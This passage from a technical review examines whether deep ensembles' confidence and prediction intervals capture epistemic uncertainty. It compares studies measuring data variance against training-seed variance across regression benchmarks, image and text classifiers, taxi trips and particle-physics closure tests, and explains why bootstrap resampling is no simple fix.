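| Energy efficiency | 87% | 0.24 | 90% | 1.14 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 67% | 0.55 | 95% | 3.00 |
| Naval propulsion | 80% | 0.60 | 94% | 1.56 |
| Power plant output | 40% | 0.25 | 96% | 1.05 |
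| Protein structure | 41% | 0.68 | 96% | 3.32 |
| Wine quality | 39% | 0.78 | 94% | 3.16 |
| Yacht resistance | 92% | 0.45 | 94% | 2.36 |

The ensemble's coverage averages 63%, and Kompa and colleagues conclude that its intervals are overconfident. They are certainly overconfident as prediction intervals, because they leave out the noise. The ensemble consisted of 40 ordinary networks without a variance output, and each interval ran from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 40 predictions, which is the shortcut described in the first section.

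With noise of variance 16 and an estimate of variance 1, even a perfect 95% confidence interval contains only about 37% of new cylinders, which is close to the ensemble's coverage on Wine. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether the spread underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

Kompa and colleagues measured marginal coverage and note that no method can guarantee conditional coverage in general. But experimenters can measure conditional coverage for a particular function if they supply that function themselves.

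### Repeated simulation and its score

The simulation procedure from the first section does this by redrawing the targets from a known function many times. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* reduces the resulting coverages to one number, called a Brier score. For 80% intervals it is:

score = average over test inputs of (coverage at x − 0.80)²

A score of zero means exactly 80% coverage at every input. The score equals the squared gap between average coverage and 80%, plus the variance of coverage across inputs, so a method scores above zero if its coverage is 80% only on average. The score is 0.01 if half the inputs have 90% coverage and half have 70%, and also if all of them have 70%. The square root of the score is the typical deviation from 80%, which is 10 percentage points in both cases.

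Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so intervals that are too wide everywhere score at most 0.2² = 0.04, and a higher score means that some inputs have coverage below 80%. Even a perfect method would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, a typical deviation of 4 percentage points in coverage, because coverage measured on 100 simulated datasets varies by chance around 80%.

The procedure for prediction intervals is the same, except that the experimenter does not need to draw new observations. The noise distribution is known, so the experimenter can use the normal distribution to calculate the probability that a new observation falls inside each interval.

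*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* uses small simulations to show that held-out coverage can favour the wrong method. In one, a bootstrap ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout had 250 training points, few of them near the centre of the input range. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals covered 83.1% of the test observations, closer to the target than the bootstrap's 86.8%. But dropout's confidence intervals were narrowest where data were scarce, whereas they should widen there, as the bootstrap's did. In another simulation, the noise varied with the input, but both methods wrongly assumed it was constant. The bootstrap's 90% prediction intervals came closer to the target on average (86% against 83%), but its score over inputs was about twice as bad (0.011 against 0.005).

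### Eight benchmark datasets

Sluijterman and colleagues applied this test to deep ensembles. They started with eight of the ten datasets that most papers on uncertainty in regression use, leaving out the two largest. They then simulated new targets so that the true mean and variance would be known. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest to the real data and used its prediction as the mean f(x). A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions; theirs had 100 trees with at most three questions per input in each tree. They fitted another forest to the squared errors of the first and used its prediction as the noise variance σ²(x). Finally, they drew the new targets from a normal distribution with this mean and variance.

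For each dataset, the experiments used 100 simulated sets of targets and trained a new five-member ensemble on each set, for a total of 4,000 networks across all datasets. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units, and were trained for 80 passes through the data. A single hidden layer, the usual choice on this benchmark, had produced much more bias.

The experiments compared the plain ensemble's interval with that of a corrected method, which briefly retrains each member on simulated targets to estimate the data variance. Both methods use the same five members and the same average prediction, so their intervals differ only in width. The table gives the scores of the 80% confidence intervals from Sluijterman's 2025 thesis, which reprints them with an extra digit. The ensemble's score on Naval is 0.046 in the thesis but 0.036 in the original paper.

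| Dataset | Observations | Score, plain ensemble | Score, corrected | Typical deviation, plain | Typical deviation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 0.111 | 0.0784 | 33 points | 28 points |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.0821 | 0.0265 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Energy | 768 | 0.0667 | 0.0396 | 26 points | 20 points |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.0064 | 0.0078 | 8 points | 9 points |
| Naval | 11,934 | 0.0459 | 0.0213 | 21 points | 15 points |
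| Power | 9,568 | 0.124 | 0.0849 | 35 points | 29 points |
| Yacht | 308 | 0.143 | 0.115 | 38 points | 34 points |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.0257 | 0.00895 | 16 points | 9 points |

The plain ensemble's intervals are bad on most of these tasks. Its score is above 0.04 on six of the eight, so some inputs in each of those six must have coverage below 80%. The typical deviation of 29 points on Concrete could come from every recipe having 51% coverage, but it would be nearly the same if four fifths of the recipes had exactly 80% and the rest had 16%.

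The corrected method scores better on seven datasets, and on Concrete and Wine its score is about a third of the plain ensemble's. On Kin8nm the plain ensemble scores slightly better, though both scores are small. The corrected intervals have the same centre as the plain ensemble's but are wider, so they probably score worse there because they are too wide at many inputs.

More data does not ensure better coverage here. Power has about 30 times as many observations as Yacht, but its typical deviation is almost as large. More data narrows the intervals, and a narrower interval misses more often where the prediction is biased.

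The ensemble compared well with the alternatives that Sluijterman and colleagues tested. The naive bootstrap, which trains each network on resampled examples, scored worse on all eight datasets. A version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its own dropout rate beat the plain ensemble on Boston, Energy and Yacht but did worse on the other five. Its typical deviation on Kin8nm was 68 points.

### Why prediction intervals hardly change

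On Concrete, the plain ensemble's 80% confidence interval is 6.4 megapascals wide on average and the corrected one 8.7. The prediction interval grows much less, from 21.1 to 22.7. The pattern holds on every dataset:

| Dataset | Widening of confidence interval | Widening of prediction interval | Typical deviation of prediction interval, plain | Typical deviation of prediction interval, corrected |
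|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 13% | 7% | 19 points | 16 points |
| Concrete | 37% | 8% | 12 points | 9 points |
| Energy | 27% | 8% | 11 points | 9 points |
| Kin8nm | 18% | 4% | 5 points | 4 points |
| Naval | 54% | 1% | 4 points | 5 points |
| Power | 40% | 2% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Yacht | 13% | 10% | 21 points | 17 points |
| Wine | 13% | 5% | 12 points | 10 points |

Noise accounts for the difference, as in the first section's example of the halved standard error. A prediction interval 21.1 wide corresponds to a total variance of about 68, and a confidence interval 6.4 wide corresponds to a variance of about 4.3, or 6% of that total. The corrected confidence interval, 8.7 wide, implies an epistemic variance of about 8.1, nearly twice the uncorrected value. The extra 3.8 raises the total variance to about 72, which widens the prediction interval by only 3%, to 21.7.

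The remaining growth to 22.7 comes mostly from the shape of the distribution. The plain ensemble's prediction interval uses a normal distribution for all errors, while the corrected method uses Student's t distribution for the epistemic part. With five members, the t distribution's much heavier tails double the variance of that part. So even the 8% overstates the effect of the missing data variance on a prediction interval.

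The contrast between prediction and confidence intervals is most striking on Power. At each input, the ensemble's prediction intervals come within about 3 percentage points of the right coverage, which is closer than an ordinary held-out test could confirm, but its confidence intervals are off by 35 points. On this task, a user can ignore the missing term when predicting where the next observation will fall, but not when estimating f(x), as a physicist might when measuring a process through a noisy instrument.

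### How much of the shortfall the missing term explains

The arithmetic of the previous section suggests that the data variance the ensemble left out does not explain all of the improvement from the corrected method. If errors are normal and unbiased and V equals T, the 80% interval of a five-member ensemble has 72% coverage, a deviation of 8 points. Sluijterman and colleagues estimated V/T at between about 0.6 and 1 on Boston, Concrete, Energy and Kin8nm. That would put the deviation between 0 and 8 points, but the measured deviations are 33, 29, 26 and 8 points.

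Only the Kin8nm result fits. To produce a deviation of 29 points through variance alone, V would have to be about three times T at every input. The estimates are averages and the ratio varies between inputs, so it could be large at some of them. But bias more likely explains most of the excess. In the Boston simulation, Sluijterman and colleagues found test inputs where the prediction was wrong in the same direction on dataset after dataset.

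Widening an interval also helps when the ensemble is biased. Suppose its average is always off by 1.5 standard errors at some input. An 80% interval with the right width for the variance then covers f(x) 41% of the time. Making it 37% wider, as the correction does on Concrete, raises coverage to 60%, although no variance was missing. The score therefore improves both because the correction adds missing variance and because it compensates for bias, and comparing scores does not separate the two effects.

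The result does not depend much on the details of the simulated noise or training. When Sluijterman and colleagues replaced the normal noise in the Boston simulation with heavy-tailed noise, the 80% scores stayed nearly the same, at 0.109 for the plain ensemble and 0.081 for the corrected one. With extremely skewed noise, both scores got worse and the gap narrowed (0.130 against 0.116). Training without the penalty on large weights also made hardly any difference.

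### When the truth is itself a network

Changing the true function made a much bigger difference. In an appendix, Sluijterman and colleagues repeated the test on three of the datasets with a neural network instead of a forest as the true function. They trained a network on the real data, used its two outputs as f(x) and σ²(x), and then trained ensembles of the same architecture to recover f(x) from simulated targets. The scores below are for 90% confidence intervals. The forest figures come from the run without the weight penalty because that run also has results at the 90% level.

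| Dataset | Forest as truth, plain | Forest as truth, corrected | Network as truth, plain | Network as truth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Concrete | 0.086 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Energy | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

The plain ensemble's scores fall by roughly two thirds, which lowers its typical deviation from 33 points to 18 on Boston, from 29 to 18 on Concrete and from 35 to 19 on Energy. The corrected method's advantage nearly vanishes on Boston (17 points against the plain ensemble's 18) and on Energy (both about 19). It remains visible only on Concrete, at 15 points against 18.

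Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the better scores to an easier task, and the prediction errors support this explanation. On Concrete, the root-mean-square error fell from 10.3 to 6.0. A forest of shallow trees is a step function that jumps wherever the answer to one of its yes-or-no questions changes. A small network trained for 80 passes through the data smooths over those jumps, so it is biased near them. Most of this mismatch disappears when the true function is a network of the same architecture. But the targets are still random and each ensemble is trained on only one set of them, so the data variance remains.

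In the two near-ties, Boston and Energy, the interval widths compare differently. On Boston, the plain and corrected intervals have almost the same width (3.27 and 3.31), as expected near the break-even ratio of V/T = 0.6. On Energy, the corrected intervals are 56% wider on average (3.10 against 1.99) but score no better. Coverage above 90% can add at most 0.01 to a score at this level, so most of the 0.037 must come from inputs with too little coverage, and the extra width evidently did little for them. Either the misses there were too large for the extra width to cover, or most of the widening went to other inputs.

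It is a matter of judgement which simulation is closer to a real problem. The forest may exaggerate the bias, because the strength of concrete probably does not jump at a few thresholds. The other simulation favours the ensemble too much, because no real process is a network with the user's own architecture. The benefit of the correction on real regression tasks plausibly lies between the two results, which on these three datasets range from almost nothing to half of the score. In both simulations, a plain ensemble's confidence intervals have the wrong coverage at many inputs, typically by 18 points or more.

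Each simulation in these experiments used one fixed split of the inputs into training and test sets and redrew only the targets. The corrected method also estimates only the effect of new targets, so neither interval accounts for the variance due to the inputs.

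## How large the data variance is beside the training variance

The confidence interval of a five-member ensemble is too narrow on average once the data variance V exceeds about 0.6 times the training variance T. That ratio cannot be inferred from coverage scores, because bias also lowers coverage. Measuring it requires training many networks, some that differ only in their seeds and others that also differ in their data, and comparing how much the predictions vary within each group. Published measurements of V range from less than a tenth of T to more than T.

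### Fifty networks on the same targets, fifty on fresh ones

Sluijterman and colleagues made the most direct measurement in regression. They used Protein, a large protein-structure benchmark that they had left out of their coverage tests, and simulated its targets with random forests as before. They trained 50 networks on one set of simulated targets and another 50 each on its own simulated set, using the same inputs for all 100.

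The first 50 networks differ only in their seeds, so the variance of their predictions estimates T. The other 50 differ in both seeds and targets, so their variance estimates V + T. Subtracting the first variance from the second gives an estimate of V. Sluijterman and colleagues averaged the variances over 5,000 unseen inputs and repeated the procedure with larger and larger training sets.

Below about 5,000 examples, V was larger than T. Above that it was smaller but still a significant part of the total.

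For a model with a fixed number of parameters, statistical theory predicts that V falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Sluijterman and colleagues saw a slower decline, closer to 1/√N, and did not determine the cause. A likely cause is that a network fits finer detail as it gets more data. When a linear model fits p parameters to N targets with noise variance σ², its predictions at the training inputs have an average variance of σ²p/N. If σ² is 1 and a network behaves as if it had 50 parameters at N = 1,000, the variance is 0.05. If it behaves as if it had 100 parameters at N = 4,000, the variance is 0.025, so four times the data halves the variance instead of quartering it. The weight penalty in these experiments weakened as N grew, which would encourage the network to fit finer detail.

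The slower decline makes it harder to collect enough data to ignore V. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so halving the width of an interval that reflects only V takes four times the data under the 1/N rule and sixteen times under the 1/√N rule.

### Four benchmark datasets

Sluijterman and colleagues ran the same comparison on four datasets from their coverage tests, again with two groups of 50 networks, to check the estimate of V that their corrected method gets from retraining. The table therefore has two estimates of V, one from subtraction and one from retraining. The variances are averages over test inputs, and the ratios are calculated from those averages.

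| Dataset | V + T | T | V by subtraction | V by retraining | V/T by subtraction | V/T by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.44 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Concrete | 13.03 | 6.45 | 6.58 | 6.02 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

By subtraction, the ratio of data variance to training variance is almost exactly the break-even value of 0.6 on Boston and Kin8nm, somewhat higher on Energy and near 1 on Concrete. If the errors were normal and unbiased, the 95% interval of a five-member ensemble would cover f(x) about 95% of the time on Boston and Kin8nm, 93% on Energy and 91% on Concrete.

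The Kin8nm row is the least certain. Sluijterman and colleagues report that their two separate estimates add up to the true variance within roughly 10%. The sums are off by less than 5% on the other three datasets, but on Kin8nm the sum is 0.0033 against a measured 0.0027, which is 22% too high. Error from the subtraction may explain part of this excess. A variance computed from 50 networks has a standard error of about 20% of its value, so at a single input the subtraction would give 0.0010 ± 0.0006. Averaging over inputs reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the same 100 networks supply the predictions at every input. The true ratio on Kin8nm could plausibly be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9.

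An average ratio is also a poor guide to any one input. Suppose that T is the same everywhere and V/T is 0.2 at half of the inputs and 1.8 at the other half. The average ratio is 1 and the average coverage of the five-member interval is 91%, but the interval covers f(x) 98% of the time at the first half and 85% at the second.

Both experiments redraw only the targets, so these figures leave out whatever new inputs would add to V.

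### Many datasets times many seeds

Jiménez and colleagues redraw whole datasets, including the inputs. Their grid of 20 datasets and 10 seeds approximates what they call the reference distribution, which is the distribution of a network's prediction at one input when both the dataset and the seed are random.

In the synthetic task, the true function oscillates rapidly near x = 0 and flattens out towards x = 1, where the inputs are concentrated. It completes about seven oscillations between 0 and 0.2, but only about 7% of the inputs fall there, so a dataset of 100 examples has roughly one input per oscillation. The noise is tiny in that region and grows towards x = 1.

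With 100 training examples, the average variance of the reference distribution was 0.041, while the deep ensemble's spread was 0.007, about a sixth as large. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004, so the ensemble's spread was about a third of the reference variance.

The data variance may not make up the missing five sixths at N = 100. Jiménez and colleagues also report, in the caption to a plot of the two components, that T exceeds V at almost all of the data points. If T exceeded V at every point, T would average at least 0.0205, and a ten-member ensemble should have had a spread of at least 0.018, far above the observed 0.007.

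Two things could reconcile the statements. The average may depend heavily on a few inputs in the oscillating region where V is very large, and T could exceed V almost everywhere else. The networks may also have had different amounts of training. Jiménez and colleagues trained the reference networks for 500 passes through the data but list 50, 250 and 500 passes for the ensemble. Networks that stop early tend to stay smoother and closer together, which would lower the ensemble's spread for a reason unrelated to missing data variance. The mismatch is smaller at N = 500, where the ensemble's value is 0.004 and half of the total is 0.0065.

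The sixfold gap is therefore weak evidence for any particular ratio of V to T, but it does show that an ensemble's variance can be far smaller than the variance from redrawing both the data and the seeds.

#### Taxi trips in New York

Jiménez and colleagues studied a real task, predicting the logarithm of a taxi trip's duration, using a public dataset of New York trips. They split about 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets of 12,067, treated each subset as its own dataset and trained five networks on each, 500 in all. Each network had ten hidden layers of 300 units and was far larger than those of Sluijterman and colleagues.

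The differences that they report between the ensemble and the reference distribution imply these average variances:

| Quantity | Variance |
|---|---|
| Total, V + T | 0.0129 |
| Training variance, T | 0.0096 |
| Data variance, V | 0.0033 |
| Deep ensemble's spread | 0.0083 |

The data variance V is about a third of the training variance T, well below the break-even ratio. The ensemble's spread is close to T, as the theory predicts, and 36% smaller than the total variance of one network. But a user of a five-network ensemble would rely on the average prediction, which has a variance of V + T/5, or 0.0052. The undivided spread overstates this variance.

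The ratio could be even smaller. With only five seeds per dataset, computing the variance over seeds by dividing by 5 instead of 4 underestimates T by a fifth on average and adds that fifth to V. If the 0.0096 was computed this way, the corrected T would be 0.012 and V only 0.0009, a ratio of 0.08 instead of 0.34.

Jiménez and colleagues write that the ensemble underestimates the total variance for about 80% of the trips, but the caption to their plot of the same comparison implies 70%. The caption puts 30% of the points below the diagonal. The plot has the ensemble's spread on the horizontal axis and the total on the vertical one, so those points are trips for which the ensemble reports too much variance. Under either figure, the ensemble reports less than a single network's total variance on most trips.

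### The case for training variance

Jain and Bates make the strongest argument that a deep ensemble already captures most of the epistemic uncertainty. They support it with a theorem about a bootstrap estimate of that uncertainty and with experiments in which the training part of the estimate is much larger than the data part.

#### The experiments

They studied four classification tasks. They trained one image network from scratch on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and another on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes). For AG News, they fine-tuned a pretrained language model to sort 120,000 news articles by topic. For ISIC, a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained image model.

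On each task they made several versions of the training set by giving every example a random weight, a smoother form of the bootstrap than drawing examples with replacement. They used 25 versions and trained a 25-member ensemble on each, except on ImageNet, where they used ten versions and ten-member ensembles. They then split the entropy measure described earlier into its seed part and its resampling part. The ratio below is the slope of a line through the origin fitted to the two parts over all test points.

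| Task | Resampling part divided by seed part | Rank correlation of the ensemble's estimate and the seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate divided by seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ISIC | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The variance from the random seed was larger than the variance from the data on every task, even with 900 images. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the unaltered data, came within 16% of the seed variance and ranked the test points in almost the same order. Many uses depend mainly on this ranking, such as choosing which predictions to send to a human.

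The result held in two checks. Drawing examples with replacement instead of reweighting them raised the ratio to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on AG News and lowered it slightly to 0.61 on ISIC. When Jain and Bates kept only 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, the ratio was 0.21, so scarce data does not always make data variance dominate.

The true ratios are probably lower still. The resampling part compares seed averages from different altered datasets, and an average over 25 seeds retains 1/25 of the seed variance. The resampling part therefore includes some seed variance, which adds about 0.04 to each ratio, or 0.1 for ImageNet with its ten seeds. Subtracting it leaves about 0.07 for CIFAR-10, 0.20 for ImageNet, 0.33 for AG News and 0.62 for ISIC.

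The accuracy results are consistent with this. Averaging removes training variance, so it should help most where the random seed accounts for most of the variance. Ensembling raised accuracy over single networks from 83% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 59% on ImageNet, with almost no gain on AG News or ISIC.

#### What the theorem covers

The quantity that Jain and Bates want to estimate is the mutual information between a label and the model's parameters: how much less uncertain the label would be, on average, if one knew the correct parameters. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, which treats the parameters as random. Their first theorem gives its size when there is a lot of data. For two classes, with p the true probability of one of them, it is approximately:

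mutual information ≈ Var(predicted p) / (2p(1 − p))

If p is 0.9 and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.03, the mutual information is about 0.0009/0.18 = 0.005. The variance and the mutual information both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The second theorem states that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian quantity tends to 1 at every test input as n grows.

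The bootstrap estimate is correct, and most of it comes from the random seed. The deep ensemble measures that part, so it measures most of the correct quantity.

The weak point is that the theorem's assumptions rule out a large seed part. Jain and Bates assume that some setting of the model's parameters generated the data, that the likelihood uniquely identifies this setting, and that training solves the likelihood equations almost exactly on every altered dataset. Two seeds trained on the same altered dataset must then reach almost the same parameters. The difference between their parameters shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the seed part shrinks faster than 1/n. The total shrinks only as 1/n, so in the limit the resampling part makes up the whole estimate.

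Their own illustration shows this with a two-parameter logistic regression, where the bootstrap estimate agrees closely with an exact Bayesian calculation. The loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest point, so every seed leads to the same fit and a deep ensemble would give zero uncertainty. The agreement comes entirely from resampling the data, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean from 25 measurements.

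In the experiments, by contrast, the seed part is 1.5 to 9 times the resampling part. Networks that behave this way do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not establish that the two parts sum to the Bayesian quantity, or that the seed part is most of it. Jain and Bates concede that identifiable parameters and a correctly specified model "can certainly appear tenuous" for deep networks.

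The seed variance can also be defended on Bayesian grounds. Many functions may fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian would spread belief over all of them. If random seeds pick among those functions in roughly the right proportions, disagreement between seeds is part of the Bayesian uncertainty. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about which functions training finds and how often, which the theorem does not provide.

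The measurements do not depend on the theorem. The split of the variance into data and seed parts is an identity, and a single network's prediction varies with its seed, whatever that variation is called. Jain and Bates therefore have good evidence that the seed part is larger than the data part for single classifiers.

### Closure tests in particle physics

A long-running regression example comes from particle physics, where physicists need reliable error bars on fitted functions. Parton distribution functions describe how a proton's quarks and gluons share its momentum. The NNPDF collaboration fits these functions with neural networks. It normally trains each network, called a replica, on its own copy of the measurements with fresh random noise added, so the replicas differ in both their data and their training.

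To test the method, the collaboration runs closure tests, in which it assumes a known set of functions, generates artificial measurements from them and checks whether the fit recovers the truth. *Parton distributions for the LHC Run II* (2014) defines three levels:

| Level | What the replicas train on | What the spread adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact values without noise, the same for every replica | Extrapolation uncertainty, from the gaps between and beyond the measurements |
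| 1 | One noisy dataset, the same for every replica | Functional uncertainty, from the many functions that fit the same noisy data |
| 2 | A different noisy copy of that dataset for each replica | Data uncertainty |

Level 1 is nearly a deep ensemble, so its spread corresponds to T and the increase from Level 1 to Level 2 corresponds to V. The match is imperfect because NNPDF trains each network on half of the measurements and uses the other half to select the best stage of training. If the halves differ between replicas, Level 1 already includes some of the effect of the data.

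*Closure testing NNPDF3.0 with LHC observables* (Deans, 2015) compared the three levels on predictions for two sets of collider measurements, lepton pairs and jets. The data uncertainty was "generally dominant", with sizeable contributions from the other two. For this application, an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset would have missed the largest component. Deans also notes that the collaboration had checked the Level 2 method's coverage directly, and that the one-standard-deviation band contained the true function in 68% of cases, as it should.

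Training variance grows relative to data variance outside the range of the measurements. *Nuclear Parton Distributions from Lepton-Nucleus Scattering* (2019) applies the same tests to protons and neutrons bound inside atomic nuclei. For quarks, the extrapolation uncertainty is very small except below a momentum fraction of about 0.01, where the data stop. For gluons in the heaviest nuclei, it is large below 0.1. The wide-network formula also showed seeds dominating far from the data and label noise dominating close to it.

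Physicists still use this approach. *Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions* (2026) describes repeated Level 2 tests that compare each fit's distance from the truth with the scatter of the fits around their average. The criterion is that the 68% interval contains the truth in 68% of repetitions.

### A regression task without noise

When the targets have no noise, V comes only from the choice of inputs. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case with about 46,000 networks in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*. A neural operator is a network that takes a whole function as input and returns another function, and engineers use it as a fast substitute for a physical simulation. The task was to turn a polynomial u into 0.5u′ + 2u², where u′ is the slope of u.

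They drew 50 training sets of 250 polynomials and trained the same 15 initialisations on each, for several architectures and several densities of output points. They then split the variance of each network's relative error averaged over all test functions. In most settings the initialisation accounted for the largest share, particularly when the output points lay on a regular grid. The choice of training set had only a small effect.

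This is weaker support for Jain and Bates than it looks, because the variance of an average error is not the variance of a prediction. Suppose one training set leads to errors of 10% on polynomial A and 2% on polynomial B, and another leads to 2% on A and 10% on B. The average error is 6% both times, so the choice of training set appears to have no effect, although the predictions for both polynomials changed.

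Yen and colleagues saw this difference when they tested whether an ensemble of 15 initialisations trained on one dataset could estimate the error that networks stay below 80% of the time. For the overall error, with at least 75 output points per function, most estimates were within 10% of the value from all datasets and initialisations together. For individual test functions, many were off by more than 10%, and the estimate depended on which training set the ensemble had used. Yen and colleagues conclude that ensembles over initialisations alone can underestimate uncertainty, especially for individual predictions.

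The task also tends to make V small. Each input polynomial has only six coefficients, so 250 examples cover the possibilities well, and a network trained on a second sample of 250 learns much the same thing.

### Why the ratios differ

The table below puts the measured ratios on one scale. The first four rows come from the subtraction estimates of Sluijterman and colleagues, and the fifth comes from the taxi result of Jiménez and colleagues. The last four come from the ratios of Jain and Bates, corrected for the limited number of seeds. These last four treat a ratio of entropy measures as a ratio of variances, an approximation explained below.

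| Task | Examples | V/T | V as a share of one network's variance | V as a share of the variance of a five-member average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 0.61 | 38% | 75% |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 1.02 | 50% | 84% |
| Energy | 768 | 0.84 | 46% | 81% |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.59 | 37% | 75% |
| Taxi trips | 12,067 | 0.34 | 26% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 7% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.20 | 17% | 50% |
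| AG News | 120,000 | 0.33 | 25% | 62% |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.62 | 38% | 76% |

**Dataset size** explains part of the variation in V/T. The ratio fell as the Protein training set grew, and it roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 when Jain and Bates cut the data to 5%. But size predicts the ratio poorly across tasks. Boston and Kin8nm have the same ratio although Kin8nm has 16 times as many observations, and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images gave a much lower ratio than 900 skin lesions.

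Label noise probably matters more. In the wide-network formula, V grows in proportion to the noise variance, while T does not depend on the noise. The simulated regression targets are noisy by construction, and the physics measurements are noisy too. The class of a CIFAR-10 photograph is rarely in doubt, so a second sample of photographs would have few labels that contradict those in the first.

T depends on the network and how it is trained. The taxi networks are very deep and the CIFAR-10 networks had only 15 passes through the data, and both choices leave room for predictions to differ between seeds. On AG News and ISIC, all members start from the same pretrained model, and the seed sets only the initial weights of the new layers and the randomness of training. This may be why the ratios there are higher than on the two image tasks with networks trained from scratch.

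The method used to vary the data can make V look smaller than it is. Jain and Bates gave every example a positive random weight. A network flexible enough to fit all its training labels exactly can do so whatever the weights are, so reweighting may barely change the network, whereas a fresh dataset would change it. This could explain the jump from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 when they instead drew examples with replacement, which leaves some out entirely. Neither method adds examples from outside the dataset.

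When predictions vary only a little, mutual information is approximately the variance divided by a factor that depends on the class probabilities. The seed part and the resampling part have the same factor at a given input, so it cancels in their ratio. The choice of measure therefore mainly changes which inputs count most. In the two-class formula, a variance of 0.001 contributes 0.002 to mutual information where the class probability is 0.5 and 0.011 where it is 0.95. The approximation is rough where ensemble members disagree strongly, as they often did on CIFAR-10.

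**Whether one uses a single network or an average** matters most when reading the results. Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data, which is good advice for someone who has a single network. But extra members shrink only the training variance, T/M, so the data variance, V, becomes the larger part once M exceeds T/V. By the ratios in the table, this takes about 14 members on CIFAR-10, five on ImageNet, three on AG News and two on ISIC. In the regression tasks of Sluijterman and colleagues, it takes one or two.

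The missing term does little harm where the ratio is below the break-even value of 0.6, as it is on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, AG News and the taxi trips. There, the undivided spread of five members is larger on average than the variance of their average prediction. Boston, Kin8nm and ISIC are at the threshold, and only Concrete and Energy are clearly above it. Dividing the spread by the number of members makes it too small on all nine tasks. On the taxi trips, the divided spread would be 0.0017 for five members, a third of the actual variance of the average, 0.0052.

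## Why resampling the training set is not a simple fix

If a deep ensemble omits the data variance because its members share one dataset, the obvious remedy is to give each member a different dataset. New data are rarely available, so the usual substitute is the naive bootstrap, also known as bagging. Each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original N, so one cylinder may appear three times in a member's sample and another not at all.

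Resampling the training set works for simple models. In the earlier example of estimating a mean from 25 measurements, a plain ensemble has no spread, but averages of resampled measurements have an expected variance of 0.038, close to the correct 0.04.

The arithmetic for networks is also encouraging if we assume that resampling perfectly imitates drawing a new dataset. The members then differ in both their data and their seeds, so the expected spread rises from (M − 1)/M × T to (M − 1)/M × (V + T). The variance of the members' average is V + (V + T)/M, because all the resamples come from the same original dataset and averaging shrinks only the members' own variation. With V = 4, T = 2.5 and five members, the spread is 5.2 and the variance of the average is 5.3, so an interval based on the undivided spread has almost exactly the right width. With five members, the interval is too narrow only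 when V/T exceeds 1.5, which is higher than any ratio in the previous section's table.

Even in this ideal case, resampling has two drawbacks. The average is less accurate than a plain ensemble's, which would have a variance of 4.5. The spread also combines V and T, so with many members it approaches 6.5 while the variance of the average approaches 4. Some bootstraps avoid this mixing by holding the training noise fixed. With real networks, a further drawback is that each member trains on fewer distinct examples.

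### Why a resample holds 63% of the examples

One random draw from N examples misses a given cylinder with probability 1 − 1/N. The draws are independent, so all N of them miss it with probability:

(1 − 1/N)ᴺ

If we resample a training set of N examples by drawing N times with replacement, the probability that a given example is left out is (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 0.349 for N = 10 and 0.368 for N = 1,000, and it tends to 1/e, about 0.368. For large N, a resample therefore contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples on average. About 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times.

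A network flexible enough to fit every training label closely gains almost nothing from a second copy of the same cylinder, so training it on a resample of 1,000 cylinders is roughly like training it on 632. If the data variance V falls in proportion to 1/N, this raises V by 58%. Under the slower 1/√N decline that Sluijterman and colleagues saw on Protein, it raises V by 26%. Having fewer distinct examples can also increase the bias, which averaging the members does not reduce.

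Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the 63% figure as their reason for not resampling. They argued that the bootstrap can hurt when the underlying model has many local optima, as neural networks do. If a model has a single optimum, the ensemble members differ only if their training data is resampled or otherwise changed. Networks already differ because of their seeds, so resampling leaves each one with less data and adds diversity the ensemble doesn't need. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initial weights and shuffled data were enough for good performance, but they measured performance by scores on test data, not by the width of a confidence interval.

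*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that bagging hurt the individual networks, because they were missing training examples, and made the ensembles worse in every experiment. Giving the better networks more weight in the average did not make the ensembles match the Bayesian method used for comparison.

### The naive bootstrap in the regression simulations

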